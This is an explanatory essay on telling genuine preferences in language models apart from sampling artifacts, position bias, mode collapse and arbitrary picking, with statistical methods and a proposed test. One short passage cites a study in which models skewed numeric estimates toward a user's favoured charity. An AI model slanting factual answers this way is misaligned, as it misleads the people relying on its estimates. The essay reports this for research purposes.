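# When a Language Model's Sampled Answers Count as a Preference

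## The question, and the ideas needed to answer it

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by assigning a probability to every possible next word and then drawing one at random according to those probabilities. The same question can therefore get different answers, and asking it many times produces a distribution of answers. Researchers use such distributions to study whether models prefer some tasks or outcomes to others. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) gives practical reasons to find out. A model that prefers some tasks might steer conversations toward them or work less hard on others, and its preferences might clash with those of its users. But a preference is only one of several possible causes of a lopsided distribution.

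Suppose an investigator asks a model whether it would rather write ten one-sentence metaphors or convert ten temperatures from Fahrenheit to Celsius. The investigator asks 100 times, with the same wording and in a new conversation each time, and 90 of the answers name the metaphors. *Do LLMs have stable preferences* describes a similar real experiment in which two commercial models, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, chose between pairs drawn from twelve tasks. The ratings computed from their choices shifted when the models had to answer in a structured data format instead of free text.

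The 90 answers fit at least three readings equally well. The most natural is that the model prefers writing metaphors. Another is that the model picks arbitrarily because nothing about the options favours either. A shopper facing a row of identical tins takes one without any reason for taking that one, which philosophers call picking, as opposed to choosing. The shopper could take the leftmost tin every time and still have no reason for it. The third reading is that metaphors are a default, the answer the model gives when the prompt leaves the matter open but readily abandons when the context calls for another. For example, adding one sentence about a weather station with a backlog might change all 90 answers from metaphors to conversions.

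The result could also come from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. This training can cause mode collapse, in which a model's output concentrates on a few answers even though others are acceptable. Both tasks are acceptable answers here, so a slight lean of 55 to 45 might have grown to 90 to 10 for reasons that have little to do with metaphors. Finally, if the metaphor task came first in all 100 prompts, labeled A, the result may be a framing artifact, which is a pattern caused by order, labels, wording or answer format. In that case, the model would have favored the temperature task if that task had been listed first as A.

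Asking the same question more often does not help. By Bayes' rule, the odds between two explanations after an observation equal the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of the probabilities that the explanations gave to that observation. If a preference and a framing artifact both predict 90 metaphors in 100 answers, the ratio is 1, and the investigator should be exactly as unsure after 100,000 questions as before the first. Reversing the order of the tasks can separate the explanations, because a preference still predicts about 90 metaphors, while a pure habit of naming the first option predicts about 10.

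### From scores to sampled text

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) describes how a language model produces text. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a long list of numbers. Many successive layers of computation then update each list based on the tokens before it. The model uses the last token's list to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. After "The cat sat on the", for example, "mat" gets a high score and "aardvark" a low one. The program turns the scores into probabilities, selects a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation to select the next one.

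The conversion from scores to probabilities follows a fixed formula. If option i has score zᵢ, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over all options and T is the temperature, a setting that the user or the operator of the model chooses. With only two options, the ratio of their probabilities is exp((z₁ − z₂) / T), so everything depends on the gap between the scores divided by the temperature.

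A gap of 2.2 gives the metaphors a probability of 90% at temperature 1. At temperature 2 the same gap gives 75%, and at temperature 0.5 it gives almost 99%. As the temperature approaches zero the higher score wins every time, however small its lead: a gap of 0.01, which at temperature 1 would produce something indistinguishable from coin tosses, produces 100 metaphors out of 100. A count is therefore hard to interpret without the temperature behind it. (Wang and colleagues ran all their models at 1.)

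Here, "output distribution" means the probabilities a model gives to its possible answers to one fixed prompt, at stated decoding settings such as temperature. The 90 in 100 is an estimate of one of those probabilities. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. For them, the probability of "metaphors" is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that could end in that answer, so it can't be read from the probability of a single token.

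### What training does to the distribution

Developers first show the model the opening of an existing text and adjust its parameters to make the actual continuation more probable. Goldstein and Levinstein's example is the first sentence of *Anna Karenina*, cut off just before "way". A model with only this training is a base model. If an investigator asks a base model the two-task question, it outputs whatever might plausibly follow such a question in a document, which could be a reply from an imagined person or another question of the same kind.

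Post-training is all the training that comes after pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers continue the same kind of prediction training on sample conversations that show how an assistant should respond. But a good example can be harder to write than to recognize. In *Lecture 8* of a course on post-training, Lambert illustrates this with two short poems about an optimistic goldfish. Most people can say which poem is better more easily than they can write the better one, so developers collect comparisons too.

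Developers commonly use these human comparisons in one of two ways. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the better answer relative to the worse. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first fits a second model, the reward model, to the comparisons, and then trains the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point. The KL weight, written β, sets the strength of this penalty, and a smaller β lets the model move further away.

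The "preference" in direct preference optimization belongs to the people who compared the answers. Training on their choice of one goldfish poem over another changes the model's parameters. Whether that change gives the model a preference of its own, in any sense, is a separate question.

### Entropy and log-odds

Two numbers describe how lopsided a distribution is. Entropy measures how spread out it is:

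H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

With two options, an even split has an entropy of 1 bit, the highest possible. A 90 to 10 split has 0.47 bits, a 99 to 1 split has 0.08, and a 100 to 0 split has zero. Entropy is the same whether the 90% belongs to the metaphors or to the temperatures, so it measures how concentrated the answers are but doesn't show which option they favor or why.

Log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities, keep the direction. They are zero for an even split, 2.2 for 90 against 10, −2.2 for 10 against 90, and 4.6 for 99 against 1. In the two-option formula above, the log-odds are the score gap divided by the temperature. Many studies report log-odds as Elo points, a scale borrowed from chess ratings in which 400 points multiply the odds by ten. Wang and colleagues report a spread of more than 600 points between the question types that models choose most and least,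 which corresponds to a 97% chance of choosing the former over the latter.

Log-odds are useful because influences on a choice can be added together, at least in the simplest statistical models. Suppose a language model has a modest preference for a metaphor task, measuring 1.1 in log-odds, which alone would produce a 75–25 split. Suppose it also has a tendency of the same size to name whichever task comes first. When the metaphor task is first, the two effects add to 2.2, and the model chooses it 90 times in 100. When the order is reversed, they cancel and the split is even. An investigator who saw only the first result would overestimate the preference, and one who took the even split as proof of a framing artifact would miss it. Wang and colleagues used a statistical model of this kind, with a separate term for position, and found large position effects in several of their 20 language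 models.

### What makes a disposition a preference

From here on, a preference means a stable disposition to favour one option over another because of what the options are. This doesn't imply feeling or consciousness. Sugar that never meets water is still soluble, because it would dissolve if it did. Likewise, to say that a model has a preference is to predict choices nobody has observed, not just to restate the 90 answers. If the model prefers writing metaphors to converting temperatures, it should also choose metaphors when they are listed second, when the question is worded differently, and when it must then do the task it chooses. We would also expect some carry-over to similar choices, such as metaphors against Roman numerals.

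Wang and colleagues define preferences similarly, as "stable dispositions to choose certain kinds of tasks". The definition used here adds the clause "because of what the options are", which makes explicit what their correction for position does in practice. A model that consistently names the first option has a stable disposition to choose, but that disposition has nothing to do with metaphors. Wang and colleagues also stress the difference between stated preference, which is what a model reports in its answer, and revealed preference, which is what it chooses when it must then act on the choice.

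On the usual view, the ten answers that named the temperatures are noise around a single ranking. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports pairwise choices, across models and domains, that no single ranking can explain, and proposes that a model's choices may mix several coherent rankings. The ten answers might then come from a second ranking that places the temperatures higher, and the average of 90% would describe neither ranking.

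How much behaviour a preference has to govern is less settled. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* reports that models did not produce better work when doing so would bring about outcomes they had said they preferred, although urging them to try harder did affect the quality of their work. It concludes that choices between pairs are not evidence of values that motivate behaviour as human values do. That seems right about desire in the human sense, but a model could still have a narrower disposition that governs which option it selects and little else. An investigator who finds only that should state how much behaviour the disposition governs.

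### Rival accounts of what a preference is

Economists have argued about this for almost a century. The older view was that people choose whatever gives them the most pleasure. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed to start again by "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences*, 2006) and to define preference through choice alone. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) summarises the resulting theory as the claim that preferences are just patterns in choice behaviour. The theory is attractive for studying language models because it requires no view about what goes on inside them. It also provides a test, the weak axiom of revealed preference, under which someone who takes X when Y is available must not take Y and leave X from any other menu that contains both.

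Read literally, the consistency condition rules out the 90-in-100 case, because the model takes each task at least ten times from the same menu. Stating the condition in terms of probabilities can fix that. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen raised a more fundamental objection in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), where he argued that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's aims or norms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a polite dinner guest who is offered the last apple in the basket or nothing, and takes nothing. She would have taken the apple if there had also been an orange. Her choices break a standard consistency condition, but they make sense once we know that she does not like to take the last piece of fruit.

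This point matters even more for language models. A model that always names the first option is inconsistent if the investigator describes the options as tasks, but perfectly consistent if the investigator describes them as positions. The choices alone are not enough to determine which description is right, so the investigator has to vary the tasks and the positions separately and see which of them the answers follow.

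Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, wanted to drop the idea of revealed preference altogether. In *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory* (2000), he called the notion unclear and rejected the demand that economists avoid all reference to subjective states. Much of the case against the theory is that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. A traveller who takes the bus may like buses, or may wrongly believe that the trains are on strike. Similarly, if the prompt mentions the conversion task but leaves out the temperatures, the model may name the metaphors because they are the only task it can carry out.

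This dispute rests on a broader one about what preferences are. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, describe behaviourism as the view that preferences merely redescribe dispositions to behave, and mentalism as the view that they are real phenomena. Guala (2019), in *Preferences*, accepts neither view and treats preferences as dispositions that depend on beliefs and can have many different causal bases. That position suits language models best, because it allows a brain and a computer program to both have preferences even if they work differently, and it still leaves a cause to look for. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for such a cause in the model Gemma-3-27B and found a pattern of internal activity that predicted which tasks the model would choose. When they added the pattern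 at one task and subtracted it at the other, the chance of the model choosing the first task ranged from about 1% to about 99%, depending on the strength and sign of the intervention. The same intervention had no comparable effect in a larger model, Qwen-3.5-122B.

Interpretationists, a school in the philosophy of mind, would not need such a discovery, because they hold that having an attitude amounts to behaving in a way that the attitude best explains. Goldstein and Levinstein apply this view to language models and conclude that the crucial question is whether a model's outputs are stable enough for goals to be their best explanation. They consider the behaviour of models in games suggestive but the evidence inconclusive. To be the best explanation, "it prefers metaphors" has to predict more than "it names option A" does, which it cannot do on 100 identical prompts.

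Psychologists have raised a different doubt, about whether people have most of their preferences before someone asks. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed in the early 1970s that many people who choose a bet with a likely small win over one with an unlikely large win still put a higher price on the second bet. If both answers came from a fixed ranking, they should favor the same bet. Such findings led to the view that people often construct a preference as they answer, and that the form of the question affects the result.

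Sensitivity to framing therefore does not by itself set models apart from people, who show shifts similar to the one that *Do LLMs have stable preferences* found between answer formats. A consistent 90% may also be a fact about the model and the question together, rather than about either alone. A constructed answer can still meet the definition of a preference, but only if the model constructs the same answer when the question changes.

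The last rival concerns whose preference it would be. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a model learns to simulate many characters from its original training text, and that post-training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view the user is dealing with something like a character in a story. But a deployed assistant is in character nearly all the time, unlike an actor who plays Hamlet, who leaves the role after the performance and bears no grudge against the actor who plays Claudius. So rather than conclude that there is no preference at all, it seems more useful to attribute any preference to the Assistant, and then find out how much of it remains when the character changes. Gilg and colleagues, for example, found that an "evil" persona had preferences that ran somewhat against the Assistant's.

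### Which check excludes which explanation

These accounts differ on what a preference is, but they mostly agree that choices are evidence of one if they stay the same when irrelevant things change and respond when relevant things do. An investigator can therefore look for this evidence before philosophers settle what a preference is.

The order of the checks matters somewhat. Wang and colleagues note that models with strong position effects are more likely to choose in circles, taking X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X, so a coherence test run before any test for position effects may partly measure position. Passing one check also doesn't rule out the other explanations. For example, a model that arbitrarily picks the task with the shorter name will pass a test for position effects, because it picks the same task in either order.

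| Check | What it can exclude |
|---|---|
| Measure the output distribution at a stated temperature, from enough samples or from exact probabilities | A lopsided count due to chance or to a low temperature |
| Offer options that differ in nothing relevant, then add a small reason to take the one the model usually passes over | An arbitrary pick |
| Compare the model with its base model and with versions from different stages of post-training | Mode collapse |
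| Reverse the order, swap the labels, reword the question | A framing artifact of order, labels or wording |
| Replace the forced choice, which permits only the listed options, with one that includes a neutral option or an open answer | A framing artifact of answer format, including indifference that the format hides |
| Ask about many pairs and test whether one ranking fits them | A habit tied to a single question, or an answer constructed anew for each pair |
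| Make the model carry out the task it chose, or give something up for it | A stated preference with no bearing on action |
| Change the persona, the context and the setting, and measure steerability: how faithfully the model takes up a different position when the context asks for it | A default, or a preference that belongs to one character only |

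## Measuring the distribution: samples, exact probabilities and entropy

The 90 metaphors in 100 answers give only an estimate of the model's probability of naming the metaphors, so the investigator should first check how precise that estimate is. If the true probability is p, the proportion in n independent answers has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 0.03 here. The 95% interval, calculated with Wilson's method, is roughly 83% to 94%. (The more familiar "two standard errors either way" is unreliable near 0% and 100%.) In log-odds the interval is 1.6 to 2.8, which is wide for anyone who reads log-odds as the strength of a preference. With 900 metaphors in 1,000 answers, the percentage interval would narrow to between 88% and 92%.

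A unanimous result also gives only a lower bound on the log-odds. A model that names the conversions 3% of the time will still produce nothing but metaphors in about 1 in 20 sets of 100 samples, so 100 out of 100 puts the log-odds at about 3.5 or more.

These calculations assume that every answer comes from a new conversation. Requesting 100 answers in one reply is cheaper but measures something else. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, asked 11 models for random numbers from 15 standard distributions, both as 1,000 numbers in one reply and as one number in each of 1,000 separate calls. The median model passed a statistical test on 7% of the distributions when it gave all the numbers in one reply, but ten of the 11 models passed on none when the calls were separate.

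Each new number in a single reply depends on the numbers before it, so the better score for single replies doesn't make them the better method. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, asked models for sequences of ten integers between 0 and 10. A true random generator most often produces three repeats in such a sequence, but the post-trained models most often produced none. A reply containing 100 choices between metaphors and temperatures might likewise look balanced because each choice depends on the earlier ones.

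### Entropy from few samples

The simplest estimate of entropy, which puts the observed frequencies into the formula, is too low on average because answers that have not yet turned up contribute nothing. A model with ten equally likely answers has an entropy of 3.32 bits, but ten samples will contain only six or seven different answers on average, and the average estimate will be about 2.55 bits. If the model had a thousand equally likely answers, the estimate from ten samples still could not exceed 3.32 bits.

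The entropy estimate is too low by about (K − 1)/(2n ln 2) bits, where K is the number of possible answers and n is the number of samples. For a choice between two tasks, with 100 sampled answers, the bias is less than a hundredth of a bit, which is negligible. It matters for open questions, such as what the model would like to do next, and for comparisons between models. The bias is larger for the model with more varied answers, so taking ten samples each from a base model and its post-trained version will tend to understate the difference in entropy between them.

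*SENECA* (McCabe and Huang, 2026) compares several corrections. Some first estimate the missing mass, the total probability of the answers that have not appeared. A classic estimate is the share of the sample made up of answers that occurred exactly once. If four of ten sampled answers occurred once, the estimate is 40%. This rule fails when all ten answers differ, because it assigns 100% of the probability to unseen answers and none to those in the sample.

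McCabe and Huang instead assume a value for the missing mass, use it to correct the distribution, and calculate the missing mass expected under that corrected distribution. Their method searches for the value at which the assumed and expected missing mass agree. In simulations with 72 distributions and ten samples at a time, it had the lowest average error whenever there were more possible answers than samples. However, no estimator is unbiased in general, and the ones with the least bias tended to vary most from sample to sample. An investigator who can take more samples should probably do so.

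### What decoding adds

A count also depends on the decoder, the part of the program that selects tokens from the model's probabilities. Someone who knows the temperature can undo its effect. If a model names the metaphors 98.8% of the time at temperature 0.5, the log-odds are 4.4. Multiplying by 0.5 gives 2.2, which corresponds to 90% at temperature 1. This is impossible at temperature 0, where the results show which option scored higher but not by how much.

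Even the order of a model's top answers can depend on the computer it runs on. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, a study of how models choose random numbers, Ansari (2026) ran the same models on two computers that round numbers differently. At temperature 0, the results matched in 117 of 125 conditions. In the other eight, rounding could decide which of two nearly tied answers ranked first, so a model could give one answer every time on one computer and another every time on the other.

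Working backwards from a known temperature is also safe only when the answer is a single token, because the decoder applies the temperature to one token at a time rather than to the complete answer. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model gives 50% to "Convert temperatures" and 25% each to "Write metaphors" and "Write limericks". At temperature 0.5, "Convert temperatures" stays at 50%, because "Convert" and "Write" are tied as first words, and "metaphors" and "limericks" are tied as second words. Applying the same temperature to the complete answers would raise it to 67%.

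Most decoders can also discard unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The decoder then rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 100%. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) used the recommended settings for the Qwen3 models, which are temperature 0.6, top-p 0.95 and top-k 20. If a one-token choice favors metaphors over conversions by 90 to 10 at temperature 1, lowering the temperature to 0.6 changes the split to 97.5 to 2.5. Top-p then removes the conversions because the metaphors alone exceed 95%, and the investigator records 100 metaphors out of 100. Any probability of metaphors above about 85% at temperature 1 would produce the same record.

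Gu and colleagues also tested whether other sampling settings would make models sample evenly when asked to. They varied the temperature from 0 to 2, and top-p and top-k over wide ranges, but the models failed the statistical tests at every setting. Raising the temperature as high as 10 did not fix the problem either, and it produced many unusable answers.

Investigators can't choose the sampling settings for some current commercial models. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove temperature, top-p and requests for token probabilities whenever reasoning is on, and reasoning can't be turned off in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit temperature, top-p and top-k. Reasoning is always on in these models too, and developers can't write the opening words of the reply. Investigators can therefore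 only sample repeatedly, and the resulting count reflects both the model and its provider's decoding. They can still record the model version, the date and the reasoning effort.

### Reasoning, refusals and invalid answers

When a model writes out reasoning before it answers, the probability of an answer is

P(answer) = Σᵣ P(r) × P(answer | r)

where the sum runs over every reasoning text r that the model might write. Suppose 90% of these texts settle on the metaphors and 10% on the temperatures. At the end of any one of them, the next-token probability is close to 100% for the task that the text has already settled on. An investigator who recorded that probability would report an entropy near zero, although the model's answers split 90 to 10 and have an entropy of 0.47 bits. Gu and colleagues mostly counted sampled answers for this reason.

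Turning the reasoning off makes the probabilities easier to read but may change them. When Gu and colleagues turned it off and asked for a random number from 1 to 100, Qwen3 always answered 42. With reasoning on, Coronado-Blázquez (2025), in *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, found up to about 40 candidate numbers in a single reply from a small version of DeepSeek-R1. The number the reasoning seemed to settle on often differed from the final answer. An investigator should therefore treat the two modes as having separate distributions and read the choice from the final answer.

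Some replies contain no choice. Suppose the model names the metaphors 45 times in 100, names the temperatures five times and refuses 50 times. The metaphors then make up 90% of valid answers but less than half of all replies. If the model had been forced to choose every time, their share could have been anywhere from 45% to 95%. A paper that reports the percentage among valid answers should therefore also report the share of invalid replies.

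In Ansari's study, the base version of Mistral-7B seemed to spread its random numbers more evenly than any other model. However, only 2.7% of its output probability went to valid numbers, so the even spread described only a small fraction of its output. Ansari excluded the model, which would otherwise have changed a headline result.

Refusals and preambles also make a common shortcut unreliable, that of comparing the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the first token of the reply. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that this shortcut heavily misrepresented the full text answers of instruction-tuned models, especially where sensitive topics made refusal likely. Preambles can cause such a mismatch. In Ansari's data, the small model Qwen3-0.6B, with its reasoning off, began its reply to a request for a number with "Sure" 41% of the time and "Let" 19% of the time. The first-token probabilities of the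 digits show little about the numbers that follow these openings.

### Grouping free text by meaning

In an open answer, the model might choose the same task by writing "the metaphors", "I'd take the creative writing one" or "Task A, please". If ten such answers were all worded differently, treating each string as a separate outcome would give an estimated entropy of 3.32 bits, even though the answers all make the same choice and the entropy of the choices is zero. The investigator therefore has to group the answers by meaning before computing the entropy.

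Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) set out the standard way to do this in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They built on a method that co-author Lorenz Kuhn and others had introduced the year before. They sampled ten answers to each question and put two answers in the same group if a second language model or a specialised program judged that each implied the other. They then computed the entropy over the groups, weighting each group by the model's token probabilities where these were available and otherwise by the number of answers in it.

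They wanted to detect answers that were both wrong and arbitrary, and grouping helped. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, a wrong answer had a higher semantic entropy than a right one about 79% of the time, compared with 69% for entropy computed over the wording. But grouping errors can also raise the entropy when there is probably no real uncertainty. For a question about when a British satellite broadcaster launched its digital service, the method treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers.

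Whether two answers count as the same depends on what the investigator wants to know. "The metaphors, though I'd be happy with either" belongs with "the metaphors" in a study of which task the model selects, but perhaps not in a study of how strongly it favours one. Fixing the grouping rule before looking at the answers is safer, since the choice of groups can change the entropy considerably.

Semantic entropy has the same downward bias as any other entropy estimated from ten samples. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, corrected for this bias by estimating how many meanings the sample had missed. If n = 10 answers contain k = 5 meanings, and f = 3 of those occur only once, one of their formulas gives kn/(n − f) = 50/7, or about seven meanings in total. They used the larger of this figure and a second estimate,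 based on how closely the answers imply one another, to correct the observed frequencies. They compared the result with the semantic entropy from 100 samples, which they treated as the true value. The corrected estimate had a smaller error than the standard one for all five models on all four question sets. For Gemma-3-12B on biomedical questions, the mean squared error fell from 1.79 to 0.69.

### Exact probabilities and the choice of a number

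Answers fixed by fact can also have low entropy, so even a carefully measured low entropy is not evidence of a preference. If the investigator asked which of the two tasks involves temperatures, a competent model would name the conversions every time. Farquhar and colleagues asked which country has fado as its national music, and the sampled answers all named Portugal. Consistent errors, such as misconceptions learned from the training text, have low entropy too.

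A request for a random number avoids this problem, because no number is the correct answer. Coronado-Blázquez asked six models for random numbers in 75,600 calls, 100 for each combination of model, language, range and temperature. The models often returned the same few numbers, such as 5 and 7 for the range 1 to 10. West and Potts asked several versions of Llama 3.1 for a random number from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 valid answers from each. The base versions' answers were much closer to uniform than those of the post-trained versions, which strongly favoured 7.

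When there are many possible answers, sampling noise can hide how uneven a distribution really is. One measure of unevenness is the total variation distance from uniform, the share of probability that would have to move to make every answer equally likely. It ranges from 0 to 1 − 1/N for N possible answers. In 100 draws from a uniform random generator over 1 to 100, some numbers turn up several times and others not at all, so the measured distance would average about 0.37 even though the true distance is 0. The base models in Ansari's study had a median true distance of 0.24 over the same range, which is smaller than the distance produced by sampling noise alone.

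Ansari removed the noise by computing the probabilities directly. The prompt requested a random integer between 1 and N and nothing else. For each integer n, the probability is

P(n) = Σᵥ [∏ᵢ P(vᵢ | prompt, v₍<ᵢ₎)] × P(stop | prompt, v)

Here v is a way of spelling the number in tokens, with or without a leading space, and the product multiplies the probabilities of those tokens. The last factor is the probability that the model stops right after the number. It is needed because some longer numbers, such as 17, also begin with "1". Suppose the model spells numbers digit by digit and writes "1" first 60% of the time, but stops there in only 10% of those cases. The probability of answering 1 is then 6%, and most of the remaining 54% belongs to longer numbers such as 14 and 17. Without the stop factor, the calculation would assign the whole 60% to 1 and count the longer numbers twice.

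As a check, Ansari sampled 5,000 replies from one model. The most common number had 58.7% of the valid answers, against a computed 57.9%.

Fifteen base models could be compared with their instruction-tuned versions, and in every case the tuned version's distribution was less uniform. The table shows five of these pairs for numbers from 1 to 30, where the largest possible distance from uniform is 0.967.

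| Model | Distance from uniform, base | Distance from uniform, tuned | Most probable number, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-4b | 0.135 | 0.966 | 5 → 17 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.445 | 0.960 | 17 → 15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.107 | 0.623 | 25 → 14 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.063 | 0.520 | 19 → 17 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.145 | 0.260 | 17 → 17 |

After tuning, gemma-3-4b's entropy fell from 4.83 bits, close to the maximum of 4.91, to less than 0.01, which is about as large a drop as possible. The probability it gave to 17 rose from slightly less than an equal share to 99.96%. Nothing in the request favours 17, so a probability close to 100% does not by itself show that a model has a reason to favour its answer.

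Tuning did not shift the models toward the same number, either. The probability of 17 rose in ten pairs and fell in five, and Qwen3-1.7B almost stopped returning it and favoured 15 instead. The tuned models were more alike in the numbers they rarely returned. Excluding the ends of the range, base models returned multiples of 10 roughly as often as uniform sampling would. Tuned models returned them at 12% of that rate for numbers up to 20, 6% for numbers up to 30 and almost never for numbers up to 100. Base models already returned the first and last numbers less often than those in between, and tuned models almost never returned them. Tuned models consistently favoured odd numbers only in the largest range, where they did so in 27 of 33 conditions.

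Because the calculation starts from the model's own probabilities, it can also measure how much the decoder contributes. At temperature 1, top-p sampling at 0.95 increased the distance from uniform by a median of 0.035 and at most 0.082, less than the smallest increase from tuning in the 15 pairs (0.115). So at this temperature, nearly all of the concentration came from the models themselves. The decoder had its largest effect at temperature 0.7, when top-p raised the probability of Qwen3-0.6B's leading number from 58% to 80% on one computer and to 68% on the other.

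The finding that tuning concentrates the answers seems solid for small open models, although 15 out of 15 is weaker evidence than it looks because eight of the pairs come from the Qwen family. Some of the difference could also come from the prompts, since the base models completed a pattern with two worked examples, while the tuned models received a chat request with the opening "Answer: " already in place. Ansari used one main wording, kept reasoning off and tested no model above 8 billion parameters. However, West and Potts found a change in the same direction at 70 billion parameters, where both the base and the tuned models were further from uniform than their smaller versions.

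For larger commercial models, the evidence comes from sampling. Gu and colleagues told three recent Gemini models to act as a security patrol that inspects one of four servers, and to select each server with equal probability. Over 1,024 separate calls, the least inspected server received between 0.1% and 3.4% of the inspections, depending on the model, instead of 25%.

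## Telling a preference from an arbitrary pick

*Picking and Choosing*, a 1977 paper by the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser, distinguishes picking from choosing. A person chooses when they prefer one option to the others, and picks when, like the shopper with the identical tins, they have no such preference (Champagne, *Don't Be an Ass*, 2015). In *Opting*, Ullmann-Margalit warns against equating picking with trivial decisions, because picking occurs whenever the reasons are equally balanced, even if a great deal is at stake.

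An arbitrary pick still has a cause. The social theorist Jon Elster suggested that something about the situation, such as how visible an option is, might lead a person to one of several equally good options. Champagne replies that adding such a cause turns picking into choosing. If that were right, language models could never pick, because a computation determines the probability of every answer they give. *Non-Reasoned Decision-Making* (Stone, 2014) more usefully distinguishes causes from reasons. It starts from the view that everything people do has causes, but the reasons they know of sometimes fail to single out an option.

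A language model's preference should differ from an arbitrary pick in how it holds up against other considerations. A model that chooses the task with the shorter name only to break ties should switch as soon as it has any reason to take the other task, whereas a model that prefers writing metaphors should keep choosing to write them until the other task offers enough to make up for the loss.

### What the split leaves open

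We can't tell from the original split which of these is happening, because a tie-breaking habit can lower the entropy as much as a strong preference can, as we saw with the tuned models' "random" numbers.

Answers that depend on the content of the options are better evidence of a preference, but they aren't enough either. In *Consistency Without Alignment*, Huynh (2026) had seven language models hint at a hidden pair of objects by choosing one description from a fixed menu. The task was about how the models balanced fitting the pair against distinguishing it from the other candidates. For a grapefruit and a faucet, "about the size of a football" fits best, while "about the size of a chicken egg" distinguishes the pair better. Huynh scored the answers in three ways, which gave 21 combinations of model and scoring rule. The answers reliably depended on the objects in all 21, but in eight, the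 balance between fitting and distinguishing was statistically indistinguishable from that of a program choosing descriptions at random.

An even split is just as hard to interpret. The model might be indifferent, meaning that it values both tasks equally. It might prefer one task but also have a habit of choosing by position that cancels that preference. Or the tasks might be incomparable, meaning that neither is better, but they aren't equally good.

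Incomparability is easiest to see in a human case. Ullmann-Margalit mentions someone with the talent to become either a concert pianist or a mathematician. Suppose neither career seems better to this person. If the two were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary for mathematicians would decide the choice, just as a coin taped to one of the identical tins would. But many people would still be undecided, so the careers are not equal for them. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument, and it suggests a test for language models.

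### The small-improvement test

The investigator adds a minor benefit to the task that the model names less often, and then counts the answers again. Suppose the benefit is a ten-cent donation to a children's hospital, which the prompt promises if the model names that task. The test then has five steps:

1. Ask the original question in both orders, in at least 100 new conversations each. If the orders give different results, biases may be cancelling in one of them.
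2. As a control, offer two identical copies of the metaphor task and count how often the model names the first. Then attach the donation to the copy it names less often.
3. Attach the donation to the less chosen task in the original pair.
4. If little changes, raise the donation in steps until the answers switch.
5. Remove the donation and change something irrelevant that might reverse a habit, such as the order of the tasks or the length of their names. If the majority switches to the other task, repeat step 3 from that side.

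The control is necessary because adding something to an option doesn't always improve it. Champagne points out that a trace of extra matter need not make an option more attractive, and ten cents might not affect the model's choice. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein et al., 2026) found that donations sway some models much more than others. In its experiments, the user asked for an estimate of a quantity, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and said that money would go to a good or a bad cause depending on whether the estimate exceeded a threshold. About 90% of the estimates from Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell on the side that helped the good cause, compared with 58% for GPT-5.6. If a donation makes no difference even between two identical tasks, the investigator needs a different benefit.

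The table gives invented probabilities that a model names the metaphors, under three explanations of the same 90%.

| Explanation | No donation | Ten cents for the conversions | $1,000 for the conversions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference, with a habit that breaks ties in favour of the metaphors | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| Incomparability, with the same habit | 90% | 87% | 5% |
| Strong preference for the metaphors | 90% | 84% | 10% |

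Suppose the model still names the metaphors 86 times in 100 when ten cents is added to the conversions. This practically rules out indifference, under which we would expect about eight. But it barely changes the odds between incomparability and a strong preference, because we would expect nearly the same result under both (the likelihood ratio is about 1.1). The large donation doesn't help much either, since it would make the model switch to the conversions in both cases.

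The last step can distinguish a strong preference from a habitual choice between incomparable tasks. Suppose the habit depends on the order of the tasks. If the tasks are incomparable, reversing the order makes the model name the conversions about 90 times in 100, and adding ten cents to the metaphors doesn't restore their majority. A model with a strong preference for the metaphors names them in either order. When the original split is even in both orders, adding ten cents to either task should produce a large majority for that task if the model is indifferent, but leave the split roughly even if the tasks are incomparable.

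All this assumes that the habit only breaks ties, as it would for a sensible shopper. A language model's habits may not work that way. If influences simply add up in log-odds, a habit of 2.2 minus an opposing benefit of 0.5 leaves 1.7, and the model would still name the metaphors about 85% of the time, much as if it preferred them. The identical copies can test for this. Suppose the model names the first copy 90% of the time, and still names it 85% of the time when a small donation is attached to the second, even though larger donations do sway it. Then a small benefit isn't enough to override the habit, and if the model also sticks with its answer in the original pair despite a small benefit, that is weak evidence of a preference.

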